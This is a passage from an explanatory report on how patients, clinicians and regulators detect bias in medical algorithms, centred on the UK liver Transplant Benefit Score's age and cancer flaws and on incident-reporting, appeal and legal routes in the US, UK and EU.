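| Black | White | 0.97 (not significant) |
| Master's or doctoral degree | Four-year college degree | 1.38 |
| Fair or poor health | Good health or better | 1.89 |

The pattern has exceptions. Black patients reported about as many serious mistakes as White patients, and sicker patients reported more than healthier ones. The survey included only 75 Spanish speakers, too few to show much about them. It also can't show whether a group with few reports had better notes or was less likely to find the errors. The second explanation seems more likely for differences by education and language, because finding a mistake in a medical note requires fluent reading.

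Suppose patients with another home language find and report serious mistakes 0.6 times as often as English speakers when the notes are equally good. A hospital then introduces a scribe that makes serious mistakes 50% more often in these patients' notes. For every 100 reports from English speakers, the hospital would receive about 90 from an equal number of patients with another home language (100 × 1.5 × 0.6). A manager who counted the reports would conclude that the scribe worked slightly better for the patients with another home language.

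Patients also have to read their notes before they can correct them. In Bell and colleagues' survey, 27% of those who had read four or more notes had found a mistake, compared with 10% of those who had read one. But OpenNotes, which promotes patients' access to their records, summarises a study of cancer patients which found that many of the most vulnerable groups are less likely to read their notes.

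Some patients notice a problem but say nothing. *An Evaluation of AI‐Generated Clinical Notes in the OpenNotes Era* mentions patients' fear that clinicians will see them as difficult if they dispute an error. This fear is probably stronger in people who depend on the same clinic for years.

When a chatbot used at home causes harm, the people who could investigate may never hear about it. *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions* (2025) points out that after a catastrophe, nobody is likely to search the patient's chat history for the advice that led to it. The same paper warns that chatbots may give systematically worse advice to patients with little formal education, so these patients could suffer a disproportionate share of the unreported harm.

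### What disclosure rules can add

Some US states now require health providers to tell patients about some uses of AI. California's Assembly Bill 3030, which took effect in January 2025, covers messages that generative AI writes about a patient's clinical information. Providers must include a disclaimer and instructions for reaching a human, unless a licensed clinician has read and reviewed the message. The law also leaves out most of the systems that could be biased against a patient, such as risk scores and image readers, because they do not write messages to patients.

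Texas has broader rules. Senate Bill 1188, in effect since September 2025, requires practitioners who use AI for diagnosis to tell their patients and to review the records the AI creates. The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in effect since January 2026, requires providers to tell patients when they use AI in their care. They must do so by the day treatment begins, except in emergencies. Neither state's rules require providers to tell patients what a model was trained to predict or how accurate it is for people like them.

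The best argument that disclosure helps people detect flaws is that they cannot question a system they have never heard of. In Arkansas, it took a lawsuit to find out that an algorithm had set patients' home care hours. Patients who know that an AI scribe drafted the note may read it more carefully, particularly if they are told at the right time. According to Physicians Practice (2026), patients want to hear about a scribe early in their visit, and 57% prefer to be told face to face.

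A general notice that AI is in use gives patients nothing to check. Hospitals often use several AI systems at once, so a form with the line "we use AI in your care" would apply to almost every patient and would not identify which model was used for which decision. Labeling answers as AI-generated could also reduce trust in accurate answers without helping patients spot the inaccurate ones. Shekar and colleagues found that people trusted accurate AI answers more when told that the answers came from a doctor.

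Explaining AI to patients may make them less watchful. In Colliver and colleagues' survey, 32% of people who reported no understanding of AI were comfortable with its use in diagnosis, compared with 93% of those who reported a good understanding. People who already like AI may read more about it, so this does not prove that explanations increase acceptance. But 61% of respondents said that a clear explanation would make AI in their care more acceptable. Patients can have good reasons to accept it, and disclosure serves their right to make that choice even if it never uncovers a flaw. Mello and colleagues argue for disclosure on the basis of informed consent, the duty to tell patients what matters to their decisions.

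Patients could check more if the notice listed the facts about them that the software had used. Arkansas began to do something like this after losing in federal court, when it gave people lists of the answers that had changed since their last assessment. Such a list can expose a faulty input. One assessor had recorded that a person had no foot problems because the person was an amputee, and anyone who read that answer could have objected. The list would not have exposed the diabetes error, because the software ignored people's answers about diabetes even when they were correct.

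## The UK liver transplant score: a flaw that patients and surgeons found

Liver patients in the UK had a much earlier chance to object than the Arkansas plaintiffs, who had to sue the state to find out how it had set their hours. The UK health service took comments on a new transplant score years before using it. In 2015 a patient group warned that the score would underestimate how much younger people gain from a transplant. The health service began using the score in 2018 without fixing the flaw. A patient, several doctors and a review committee have since raised much the same concern.

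### How the score ranks patients

NHS Blood and Transplant, the public body that manages organ donation in the UK, introduced the Transplant Benefit Score in March 2018. Before that, as Allen, Taylor and colleagues explain in *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*, livers went to transplant centres by geographical zone, and each centre ranked its own patients by estimated need. The score applies to livers from donors who meet the criteria for brain-stem death. Very urgent patients and some other groups, such as children, come first on separate lists. For most adults with chronic liver disease or liver cancer, software calculates a new score each time a liver becomes available:

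score = predicted survival with this liver − predicted survival without a transplant.

The patient with the highest score gets the first offer. Both predictions cover only the next five years. Under the current rules, NHS Blood and Transplant's *Deceased Donor Liver Distribution and Allocation* (2025), the calculation uses 16 facts about the patient, including age and blood test results, and six about the donor.

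The developers fitted two statistical models to earlier patients' records, one for survival on the waiting list and one for survival after a transplant. In *Does the UK’s liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?*, Narayanan, Wang and colleagues call the score AI because it comes from data and is too complex for a doctor or patient to work through in their head. A reader objected in a comment on the essay that this kind of regression is ordinary statistics.

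The score is a fair test of whether users can catch a bias, even if one doesn't call it AI. Doctors and patients receive a prediction based on records they have never seen, as they do with an image reader or an LLM, and it determines who is offered treatment. The test is easier than most because the same inputs always give the same score and NHS Blood and Transplant published the list of inputs.

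### Five years instead of a lifetime

Consider two invented patients, Nia, who is 30, and Tom, who is 62. A liver that suits both of them becomes available.

| | Nia, 30 | Tom, 62 |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted survival over the next five years, with a transplant | 1,600 days | 1,600 days |
| Predicted survival over the next five years, without one | 850 days | 250 days |
| Transplant Benefit Score | 750 | 1,350 |
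| Predicted survival over a lifetime, with a transplant | 30 years | 12 years |
| Predicted survival over a lifetime, without one | 3 years | 1 year |
| Lifetime benefit | 27 years | 11 years |

Tom gets the liver, although Nia would gain more than twice as many years from it. The score counts only the first five years (1,825 days), so it leaves out the 25 years that Nia could expect to live after that.

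The cap also means that predicted survival with a transplant has little effect on the score. Narayanan and colleagues point out that because about 85% of patients survive five years after a transplant, most groups have about the same predicted survival with one, roughly 4.5 years out of five. Differences between patients' scores come almost entirely from the other prediction, how long they would live without a transplant. The score was supposed to reflect both a patient's need and how much a transplant would help, but in practice it mostly measures need.

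Choosing Tom is defensible because he may die within months, while Nia can probably wait, and both will live if a second liver arrives in time. But the software repeats the calculation for the second liver, and by then other people in their sixties may have joined the list. Nia could keep losing out to them until she is extremely ill.

The developers chose five years because they had no data for a longer period. As with the care-management score that Obermeyer and colleagues studied, the convenient target variable differed from the one that users cared about.

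### The warning in 2015

In November 2013 a working group began comparing ways to offer livers, looking for the one that would lead to the fewest deaths on the waiting list and the longest survival from the day a patient joined it. A year later it recommended a score based on benefit. A patient group formally replied that the proposed cap "underestimates the gain in life years by predicting lifetime gain over 5 years". It also said that young adults would have to compete directly with all other adults, and that a long wait could harm their chances of a career and a family.

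The patients identified this group-level disparity before the software had ranked anyone. They didn't need to compare cases, because they knew what the model was designed to predict. The doctors who used the US care-management score could observe thousands of patients, but they had little reason to think about what it predicted.

The patients could tell which group would be worse off, but not by how much. The developers could measure this better because they simulated the score on past patients before adopting it. Allen and colleagues report that the simulations compared allocation models by deaths on the waiting list and by years of life. Both totals can improve while one age group does worse. Narayanan and colleagues could not establish why the warning had no effect, and suggest that the developers may not have realised how severe the age bias would be. In their 2024 paper, the developers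 listed the five-year limit among the score's limitations without mentioning that it puts younger patients at a disadvantage.

### How cancer raised predicted survival

The score had a second flaw, which affected people with hepatocellular carcinoma, a cancer that starts in the liver. If two patients were otherwise identical, the software predicted that the one with cancer would live longer without a transplant. Longer predicted survival without a transplant lowers the score, so having cancer moved a patient down the list.

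The developers had built separate models for patients with and without cancer, using records from two different groups. The cancer patients in those records may have been healthier in other ways. Each model could look reasonable on its own, and the absurd result appeared only when someone ran the same patient through both.

Cancer patients rarely received livers through the score in its first three years. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme* (2021) describes simulations based on 559 donors and 1,194 patients from 2018–19. Cancer patients made up 21% of the list, but the existing score put them first for only 5% of livers. They actually received 12%, because the top-ranked patient does not always get the liver.

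The update took effect in October 2022. Surgeons and liver doctors described the implausible predictions in *The Lancet* the following March, and Stutchfield, Attia and colleagues replied to letters about that article in the same journal in July, in *UK liver transplantation allocation algorithm* (2023). These clinicians explained the anomaly to the public, but their published criticism cannot have prompted the update because it came afterwards. Patient charities credit the scheme's own monitoring. Unlike individual doctors, the monitors could compare cancer patients' share of the list with their share of the livers.

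The score was hard to update because it needed survival estimates for all five years after a patient joined the waiting list, and the registry held few deaths from the later years. Most patients had received a transplant, died or left the list for another reason within two years. After running 14 simulations, the working group recommended a version that took baseline waiting-list survival from published studies. In the simulation, this version gave cancer patients 15% of livers.

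It also gave fewer livers to younger adults.

| Age | Share of patients on the list | Share of actual transplants | Share of transplants in the simulated update |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17–49 | 31% | 28% | 24% |
| 50–59 | 34% | 33% | 30% |
| 60 and over | 33% | 38% | 45% |

Some of the shift may reflect the difference between a simulation and real transplants, in which doctors decline some offers. The working group attributed the shift to cancer patients being older than others on the list, and recommended the update anyway. NHS Blood and Transplant corrected one disparity seven years after the patient group's warning, but its statisticians expected the change to send more livers to older people.

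### Sarah Meredith and the public calculator

Sarah Meredith, a 31-year-old with cystic fibrosis and other genetic conditions, learned of the score by accident while waiting for a liver. Narayanan and colleagues retell her story from a *Financial Times* investigation of November 2023. Her liver doctors lacked basic knowledge of the algorithm. When she asked the NHS to explain it, staff repeatedly told her that she wouldn't understand. She also discovered that no doctor could override her score and that she could not appeal against it. A national panel heard appeals only about who could join the waiting list.

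Meredith then found a web calculator that let her see how heavily the score favoured older patients. Ewen Harrison, a surgeon and data scientist who had co-written some of the criticism of the score, had built it with his team.

With such a calculator, anyone can run a paired-case test on a patient's age. The liver score is a fixed formula, so a single pair shows exactly how much age affects that patient's result, whereas testing an LLM this way would take hundreds of pairs. Meredith did not need the training data, other patients' records or any knowledge of regression.

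Users cannot tell from the calculator whether the difference is justified. If 62-year-olds die much sooner without a transplant than 30-year-olds with the same test results, a score that measures need should favour the older patients. Checking whether they do die sooner requires records of what happened to patients.

Palak Trivedi, a liver specialist in Birmingham, told the *Financial Times* that people under 45 could not score high enough for priority no matter how ill they were. Later modelling suggests that this was somewhat exaggerated.

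Doctors did have one way around the score. When a donor has died after the heart stopped, the liver goes to a transplant centre, and the doctors there choose the patient. The charity PSC Support represents people with primary sclerosing cholangitis, a bile duct disease typically diagnosed in a person's twenties or thirties. Its response to the review, *NLOS*, calls these livers a lifeline for some patients whom the score disadvantages. But they accounted for only about a quarter of transplants from deceased donors between March 2018 and September 2025, and they roughly double the risk that the transplanted liver fails.

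### Equally ill patients, unequal scores

In 2024, researchers modelled the scores of 1,808 people with chronic liver disease whom the Edinburgh transplant unit had assessed since 2002. They compared patients aged 25 to 49 with those aged 60 or over. The two groups were about equally ill by three standard measures of liver disease.

| Median prediction | Aged 25–49 | Aged 60 or over |
|---|---|---|
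| Survival over five years without a transplant | 861 days | 263 days |
| Survival over five years with a transplant | 1,573 days | 1,599 days |
| Transplant Benefit Score | 706 | 1,317 |

An older patient could score high enough to make a liver offer likely while still being too well to meet the usual criteria for joining the waiting list. Many younger patients could reach that score only if their disease was in the most urgent range.

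The figures also suggest that the cap is only part of the problem. It makes the second row almost equal by removing the extra decades that younger patients could expect. The gap in the first row comes from the waiting-list model, which predicts that older patients will die much sooner than equally ill younger ones. That prediction may be partly wrong, because patients who receive a transplant leave the waiting list and nobody observes how long they would have lived without one. The researchers warn that limited follow-up and biases in the waiting-list data could make the estimates inaccurate.

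The study provides strong evidence about how the score treats age, but weaker evidence about how the score should treat it. The researchers used patients from one unit and filled in some of the score's inputs with synthetic data. They did not show that older patients survive longer on the waiting list than the software predicts.

### The case for the score

The score's defenders can cite Allen and colleagues, who found that deaths on the waiting list fell significantly in the scheme's first two years and that survival after transplant did not get worse. Even Narayanan and colleagues accept that the scheme saves more lives than the one it replaced. They suspect that the improvement is partly due to the simultaneous move from regional lists to a national one, which would have helped very ill patients in areas that had been short of livers.

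The longer record is less impressive. Before the scheme, 10% to 11% of patients died or became too ill for a transplant within a year of joining the list, according to NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review* (October 2025). Among patients who joined in each year since, the figure has ranged from 6% to 12%. The pandemic disrupted some of those years and several centres closed temporarily, so the score did not necessarily cause the worse results.

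Lower overall mortality doesn't resolve the complaint about age. If younger patients can survive a longer wait, giving livers to older people first may reduce deaths while the younger ones lose years of health, a loss the score doesn't count. One patient, who received a liver at 39 after more than three years on the list, was too ill to work by the second year.

Defenders have also offered a medical explanation for how the score treats cancer patients. The reader who commented on the essay cites a letter to *The Lancet* in which Raj and colleagues argued that young people with cancer have more stable livers and do poorly after an early transplant because the cancer returns. This could be a good reason to make some of them wait, but it does not explain why adding cancer to an otherwise identical patient should lengthen predicted survival. It also does not apply to the Edinburgh figures, which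 concern chronic liver disease.

### Ten years from warning to review

NHS Blood and Transplant opened a formal review of the scheme and asked patients for their views. In April 2025 seven patient organisations sent a joint response, PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025), which gathered 103 signatures in a week. The organisations repeated the 2015 objection that a five-year limit underestimates the benefit to younger people, and argued that longer records were now available. They also cited the Edinburgh study, asked for the calculation to be peer reviewed, and wanted patients' quality of life to count in deciding who is offered a liver.

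By September the review committee had drafted its recommendations. PSC Support reports that the committee linked the long waits of its members to the score's weighting of age. The draft recommended:

- a scheme that does not use age as an unadjusted variable
- a calculation based on need that includes quality of life and further clinical factors
- an appeals process, to begin immediately
- a tool with which patients and others can calculate scores.

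The last of these recommendations would make official what Harrison's team had already provided. The committee's chair, Douglas Thorburn, had co-written the developers' 2024 paper, so the recommendations did not come only from outsiders.

It took ten years to get this far partly because the patients who gave the warning had no power to insist that anyone test it. Once the score was in use, patients who thought their ranking was wrong had nowhere to appeal. Deaths on the waiting list, the main measure of success, were also falling. The flaw had been in the design from the start, so no sudden change alerted anyone, as the false sepsis alarms did in Michigan.

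Slow administration added to the delay. NHS Blood and Transplant (2020) was comparing new estimates for the score more than two years before it began using them. PSC Support says that some agreed changes to the scheme had waited over five years, and calls for better IT systems. But NHS Blood and Transplant acted fairly quickly in May 2023, less than eight months after the update, when it stopped counting hospital inpatient status in the score for patients without cancer, after its monitoring committee discussed the matter.

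The age bias was harder to settle because any repair would take livers from other patients. An oximeter that misreads dark skin can be replaced without harming patients with light skin, but a liver given to Nia cannot go to Tom. The British Liver Trust, which helped to collect patients' views, explained that a scheme can put first the sickest patients, those who would live longest after a transplant, or those whose lives it would extend the most. Different patients would get livers under each rule. The 2015 group was right that the score undercounts what younger patients gain, but that does not settle how much priority they should have over someone who may die sooner.

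The October 2025 monitoring report still tracks age. The mix of age groups receiving livers from brain-dead donors had changed significantly over the years it covers, while the median age of adults joining the list stayed between 54 and 56. In November, NHS Blood and Transplant's statisticians were examining what effect the recommendations would have, according to its *Summary from Statistics and Clinical Research* (2025). Manas (2025) announced in *Medical Director Bulletin* that the review was complete and that Ian Rowe and Lisa Mumford would lead its implementation. Mumford heads the organisation's transplant statistics, and Rowe is one of the doctors who criticised the score in *The Lancet*.

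## Incident reports, patient panels, appeals and legal duties

The patient group that objected to the liver score in 2015 sent its warning to the scheme's designers, but most users of medical AI have to work out whom to tell. A nurse can file a report at the hospital, a patient can appeal an insurer's refusal, and either can write to a regulator. Most of these routes handle one case at a time.

| Route | Who may use it | What it records | Who reads it | Can it reveal a group-level disparity? |
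|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital incident report | Staff, and in some hospitals patients | One event | The hospital's safety team | Only if someone links the reports to patient records |
| US device database | Anyone; manufacturers, importers and hospitals must report certain events | One death, injury or malfunction | The manufacturer, the FDA and the public | Not without data from elsewhere |
| UK Yellow Card scheme | Anyone | One incident with a medicine or device | The UK regulator | Not without data from elsewhere |
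| Patient panel | Patients the hospital has recruited | Concerns about a proposed tool | The hospital's ethics team and leaders | It can predict one from the design but not measure it |
| Insurance appeal | The patient, or a doctor acting for the patient | One refusal | The insurer, then sometimes an outside reviewer | Only if someone compares refusals across groups |
| US civil rights complaint | Anyone who believes a provider or insurer discriminated | An allegation about one person or a group | Federal investigators | Yes, if the investigators obtain enough records |

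### Reports inside the hospital

Hospital staff usually report an incident by filling in a form with when and where it happened and how badly it harmed the patient. A safety manager then decides whether to investigate. This works well for a wrong drug dose. To report an AI error, staff also have to know that software was involved and think of its output as an incident, which is why a developer in the West Midlands interviews wanted an agreed protocol.

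A hospital can look up the patient behind a report, which a national database cannot do. If a nurse reports a strangely low risk score and doesn't mention that the patient uses an interpreter, the hospital's data team can find this in the record and count how many other patients with interpreters the software has scored. But a single hospital may receive only a few reports about any one product, so someone also needs to combine reports from many hospitals.

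In guidance from September 2025, the Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI, an association of health systems and technology companies, recommended that hospitals assess AI tools for bias and monitor them after installation. They also recommended that hospitals share reports of AI safety events with outside bodies, such as the patient safety organisations that collect confidential reports from many hospitals. This sharing is voluntary, and hospitals remove identifying details first.

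Confidentiality should make staff more willing to admit that they followed a wrong output. But it can also make bias harder to find, because the outside body can't sort reports by group if a hospital deletes the patient's race or language along with the name. The guidance is also not binding, so hospitals that never look for bias don't have to start.

### The US device database

The FDA collects reports of problems with medical devices in its MAUDE (Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience) database. Manufacturers, importers and hospitals must report certain deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions, while patients and individual clinicians can do so voluntarily. These duties apply only to software that counts as a medical device, so they probably don't cover many LLM assistants and scribes.

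In *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025) found 943 incident reports from 2010 to 2023 for 823 AI devices. Two products, a laboratory system that identifies microbes and a blood glucose meter with a smartphone app, accounted for 594 of them. Malfunctions were the subject of 857 reports, injuries of 84 and deaths of two. The device does not seem to have caused either death.

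Other researchers have reached different totals. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* counted 489 adverse events from only 36 devices. *From model failure to system harm*, a 2026 review, cites an analysis of 266 reports, of which 16% described actual harm and 4% a near miss.

The totals vary partly because researchers have to decide for themselves which devices use AI. *Current challenges and the way forwards for regulatory databases of artificial intelligence* (Ong, Kale and colleagues, 2026) examined 20 regulators' databases and found that most do not label AI devices as such. The FDA publishes a separate list of AI devices, but Ong and colleagues doubted that every device on it belonged there.

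All of these totals are small for more than a decade of use. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) found MAUDE reports for only 52 of 903 AI devices. The recalls suggest that many faults never reach the database, so the devices may fail more often than the reports indicate. Manufacturers had recalled 43 of the devices, 29 of which had no MAUDE report. Twenty-two of those also had no safety notice in the 18 European countries the researchers searched. Manufacturers may have found some of these faults themselves. The researchers matched reports to devices by name, so they may also have missed a few reports.

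Users often have no reason to report a tool that works badly. Babic and colleagues imagine a triage tool that doctors ignore because they find it useless. No patient suffers an obvious injury and the doctors don't think of the tool as broken, so nobody reports it to the manufacturer.

### Why single reports hide a disparity

The FDA's form is for reporting what went wrong with a device in one case, but many AI outputs can't be judged right or wrong from one case. Babic and colleagues give the example of a device that predicts an 80% chance of disease in a patient who turns out to be healthy. The device may be working correctly, because one in five patients with that prediction should be healthy. But if it gives the same prediction to 100 patients and only 30 have the disease, the prediction is far too high, and none of the 70 healthy patients could show this from their own case.

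Reports of even a clear-cut error, such as a missed pneumonia, cannot reveal a disparity alone. Suppose MAUDE holds 40 reports of pneumonias missed by image-reading software, 12 in Black patients and 28 in White patients. If Black patients had 15% of the pneumonias the software examined, their rate of reported misses would be about 2.4 times as high as White patients'. If they had 30%, the two rates would be equal. The reports can't show which is true, because MAUDE does not record how many patients a device has assessed.

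The reports must also state the patient's race. MAUDE has fields for age, sex, weight, race and ethnicity. The FDA publishes these details unless that would compromise the patient's confidentiality, according to its *About Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience (MAUDE) Database*. Nobody seems to have published how often reporters fill in these fields for AI devices.

Other fields are often empty. Babic and colleagues found that none of the 943 reports gave the location of the event, 32% lacked its date, and 30% lacked the reporter's occupation, compared with 12.7% for medical devices in general. RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, describes a study in which nearly 30% of all MAUDE reports over about three years were late or lacked a valid date.

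Drug reports give a rough idea of how complete the demographic details in device reports might be. *Communicating dermatologic drug safety* examined 4,793 FDA reports about dapsone, a drug for skin conditions. Age was missing from 26.6% and sex from 11.5%, and the FDA's system gave no ethnicity for anyone. Device reports go through a different process, so these percentages may not apply to them.

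The FDA has since begun to replace its old databases with a single one, the Adverse Event Monitoring System. The agency announced that it would publish reports in real time instead of quarterly and move device reports to the new system in May 2026. Chen (2026), a consultant to device makers, wrote in June that the system was now the main public source of device reports. Faster publication would help someone who already suspects a product, but it would not supply the number of patients assessed or a patient's race when the report omits it.

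Babic and colleagues propose a bigger change. Every three months, manufacturers would report a model's performance and any major changes to its training data or to the setting where hospitals use it. Regulators could also ask for results by demographic group. This would work much better for bias than individual incident reports, because a difference between groups would count even if it hadn't injured anyone. But manufacturers would need data on patient outcomes from hospitals, and they often don't get it now.

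### Yellow Cards for AI

In the UK, anyone can report a problem with medical software through the Yellow Card scheme, which the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) runs. The MHRA defines incidents fairly broadly, including events that affected a patient's diagnosis or treatment as well as those that caused or nearly caused an injury. Its examples include imprecise results and false negatives.

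In summer 2025 the MHRA urged general practitioners (GPs) to report all suspected inaccuracies in AI tools. Pulse's *MHRA asks GPs to report all AI inaccuracies to Yellow Card scheme* reports that the agency searched its database for incidents involving AI scribes and found none. Scribes were already making mistakes by then, as the physicians at UC Davis had found a year earlier.

A comment under the Pulse article by Dylan Summers, a GP, helps to explain the lack of reports. Summers wrote that a doctor who spots a mistake in a first draft of ordinary notes corrects it without reporting it, and asked why AI should be different. This is sensible for a single error, because the patient comes to no harm and reporting it would take longer than correcting it. But if an AI scribe garbles the speech of patients with one regional accent, and every GP corrects the drafts without reporting them, the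 regulator will never learn that the drafts had the same fault.

Confusion about the rules adds to the problem. Under NHS England's guidance, a product that only transcribes speech is probably not a medical device, but one that uses generative AI to summarise the consultation probably is. A GP may not know which kind the practice has bought. *Written Evidence* submitted to the UK Parliament adds that the scheme was not designed with AI in mind and that there is little understanding of what counts as an AI-related incident. It recommends training for everyone who uses such tools.

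Manufacturers have a stronger duty, since they must report serious incidents. In its guidance, the MHRA tells them that software will mostly cause harm indirectly, through what a clinician or patient does or doesn't do because of its output. This guidance at least stops a manufacturer from dismissing an incident because a doctor made the final decision.

The Yellow Card scheme is somewhat better placed than the FDA to sort reports by ethnicity because it has routinely asked for this information since 2010. In the dapsone comparison, sex was missing from only 1.8% of reports sent directly to the scheme, though age was missing from 21.7%. Like the FDA, however, the MHRA would need to know how many patients of each ethnicity a product had assessed. Outsiders face a further obstacle because the UK's public register of devices does not give the devices' names, as Ong and colleagues point out.

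### Stanford's patient panel

All these reports depend on something going wrong first. Stanford Health Care, a Californian hospital group, asks patients about AI tools before it starts to use them. Its Patient Partner Panel has 14 patients, according to Stanford Law School's *The Importance of Engaging Patients in Health Care AI Governance*. The panel began with ten volunteers in autumn 2024. Stanford HEAL-AI's *Patient Partner Panel* says the volunteers came from an existing group of patient and family advisers and differ in age, race, health and disability. Some had long careers in computer science, while others were learning about AI for the first time. Stanford trains them in the basics and pays them for their time.

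A review has four steps.

1. The ethics team writes a plain-English explanation of the tool. It covers what the tool does, why its proposers want it, what they know about its performance, and how it might affect patients and staff.
2. About four panel members discuss the tool in a video call with a moderator. They talk through the ethical problems it might cause and how they would like the hospital to resolve them.
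3. The ethicists analyse the transcript, combine it with what clinicians and developers have said, and draft recommendations for the hospital's leaders.
4. The whole panel can read the draft and suggest changes.

Stanford Health Policy's *STAT Features Stanford’s Ethical Assessment Lab for AI in Health Care* reports that patients have reshaped decisions about alert fatigue, missed diagnoses and overnight blood draws. Someone who has spent weeks in hospital knows what it is like to be woken for an extra blood test that a data scientist may see as one more input. Michelle Mello, who co-directs the programme, told the news site STAT that clinicians and managers easily "fall in love with technological solutions".

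After a year, Mello, her co-director Danton Char and two of the patients wrote that the panel gave useful advice without slowing the reviews. They know the programme best, but they have an interest in its success, and their account does not compare tools the panel reviewed with tools it didn't. It is good evidence that patients can take part in technical decisions, but it is still unknown whether patients are treated more fairly as a result.

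A panel like this could catch some biases that no individual patient would notice. If panel members learned from the explanation that a score predicts next year's costs and that the hospital will use it to find the sickest patients, somebody might well ask about people who are ill but can't get to appointments. The UK patient group spotted the five-year limit in the liver score in a similar way. But the panel's ability to spot bias depends on what the explanation includes. If the developer has never tested the tool on patients who use an interpreter, the ethics team can report only that nobody knows how well it works for them.

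The panel also reviews proposals, not patients' results. Once a tool is in use, a member who receives a strange diagnosis is in the same position as any other patient, and four people in a video call cannot detect a difference in error rates between groups. A hospital could extend the panel's role by having its data team measure the tool's results for each group after six months and asking the panel which differences matter most.

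### Appeals against insurers

Patients can challenge an insurer's refusal to pay for care, but few do. Medicare Advantage plans are private plans that older and disabled Americans can choose instead of the government's own insurance. In 2023 the insurers fully or partly refused 3.2 million requests to approve treatment in advance, according to KFF, a US health policy research organisation. Patients or their doctors appealed against 11.7% of these refusals, and the insurers fully or partly reversed 81.7% of the decisions they reconsidered. Appeals therefore overturned, at least partly, about 96 of every 1,000 refusals.

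Appeals were even rarer among people who bought insurance through HealthCare.gov, the federal marketplace. KFF found that they appealed fewer than 1% of denied claims in 2023, and that insurers upheld 56% of the appealed denials.

These figures include decisions made without any algorithm, and insurers do not separately report the decisions that involved one. The best-known claim about an algorithm comes from a 2023 lawsuit against UnitedHealth, a large US insurer. The lawsuit concerns nH Predict, software that estimates how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital. The plaintiffs allege that only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal refusals and that more than 90% of those appeals succeed. UnitedHealth denies that the software makes coverage decisions.

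A high success rate suggests that many patients who gave up could have won. It does not mean that most of the other refusals were wrong, since people with strong cases are more likely to appeal. Success can also depend on what patients can contest. Few appeals succeeded in Arkansas, where people were disputing hours set by fixed rules.

Appeals could help uncover bias if insurers used them to check the software. Each reversal is a second judgement of the same case, often with more medical information. An insurer could compare how often it reverses refusals for different groups of patients. But it would also have to review a random sample of uncontested refusals, because patients who struggle with English or have no doctor to help them may rarely appeal. If the insurer pays the claims it loses but doesn't correct the software, it will keep refusing the same care to other patients.

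In 2026 the American Medical Association, the largest US physicians' organisation, called for doctors with appropriate expertise to review insurers' AI-assisted decisions, according to JUCM. This could correct some mistakes before patients have to appeal. It would also rely on another group of doctors to catch errors, and they would know less about the patient than the doctor who requested the treatment.

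### Duties under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act places duties on the companies that make AI systems and the organisations that use them. It classes many clinical tools as high-risk. Three of its articles directly affect whether users can catch bias.

Article 14 requires manufacturers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, disregard or reverse their output, and stop them. Overseers should also be able to remain aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name.

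Article 26 applies to hospitals and other users. A hospital must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also monitor the system and make sure the inputs under the hospital's control are sufficiently representative. In the asthma clinic, this last duty could apply to Ana's incomplete notes, which are the clinic's responsibility, not the developer's.

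Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to an explanation when an organisation bases a decision on certain high-risk systems and the decision significantly affects them. They can ask what part the AI played and what the main elements of the decision were. The right covers only uses that the Act lists, such as emergency triage, eligibility for public health services and the pricing of health insurance. Many systems that read medical images are high-risk because they are medical devices, not because their use is listed, so a patient whose scan the software misread may have no right under this article. An explanation of one decision also wouldn't show how the system treats other people.

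The Act's definition of a serious incident also includes breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, including laws against discrimination. A manufacturer might therefore have to report a system that is biased against a group even if it had not physically injured anyone, though someone would first have to discover the discrimination.

Hospitals may get more time to prepare for the EU AI Act's high-risk duties. Dennstädt, Hastings and colleagues (2026), in *The EU AI Act*, give August 2026 as the date when these duties become enforceable. But in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, until December 2027 at the latest for the listed uses and August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Many hospitals would need the time, since only 26% of hospital representatives felt ready in an EU study that Dennstädt and colleagues cite. Breaches of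 the high-risk duties can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

### Duties under US federal rules

The main US rule on biased medical algorithms is 45 CFR 92.210, which the Department of Health and Human Services finalized in 2024 under the Affordable Care Act's ban on discrimination. It applies to hospitals, insurers and medical practices that receive federal money. Since May 2025, they have had to make reasonable efforts to identify which of their decision-support tools use race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability as an input, and to reduce the risk that those tools discriminate.

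The rule covers simple formulas as well as AI, so it would have applied to the race term in kidney estimates. It is weaker against biases that do not come from a listed input. The care-management score did not use race, so a hospital that checked its inputs would have had no reason to suspect racial bias. The rule's general ban on discrimination would still have applied, but the hospital would have needed results for each racial group to know that it was violating the ban.

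People who suspect discrimination can complain to the department's Office for Civil Rights. Unlike a MAUDE report, a complaint can lead to an investigation in which officials ask for a hospital's records and compare groups. Complaints are therefore one of the few ways one person's suspicion could lead officials to measure a disparity, but they depend on someone suspecting discrimination in the first place.

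In *For health AI to work, physicians and patients have to trust it*, the AMA objects that the rule creates new liability for physicians who rely on algorithms with discriminatory results. A small practice can hardly test a commercial model on thousands of patients. But the rule requires reasonable efforts, not success, and that standard should demand much less of a practice with three doctors than of a large hospital.

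Since January 2025, other federal rules have required suppliers of certified patient-record software to give users certain information about the predictive models they provide, including what data went into them. The software must also let users send electronic feedback about decision support. This requirement covers tools based on fixed clinical rules but not predictive models, where hidden biases are harder to find. The feedback record must include the tool, the user's response, the date and the place, but not necessarily the patient's race, sex or language.

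In December 2025 the department proposed to remove the requirement to disclose information about models, as part of a wider effort to reduce regulation. This would make oversight harder for the doctors and hospitals that the non-discrimination rule expects to identify risky tools, because they can't check whether a model uses race unless they are told what its inputs are.

### The dispute over responsibility

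Many of these rules rely on someone at the hospital noticing when the software is wrong. People disagree about whether making clinicians responsible helps them notice errors or only ensures that they take the blame.

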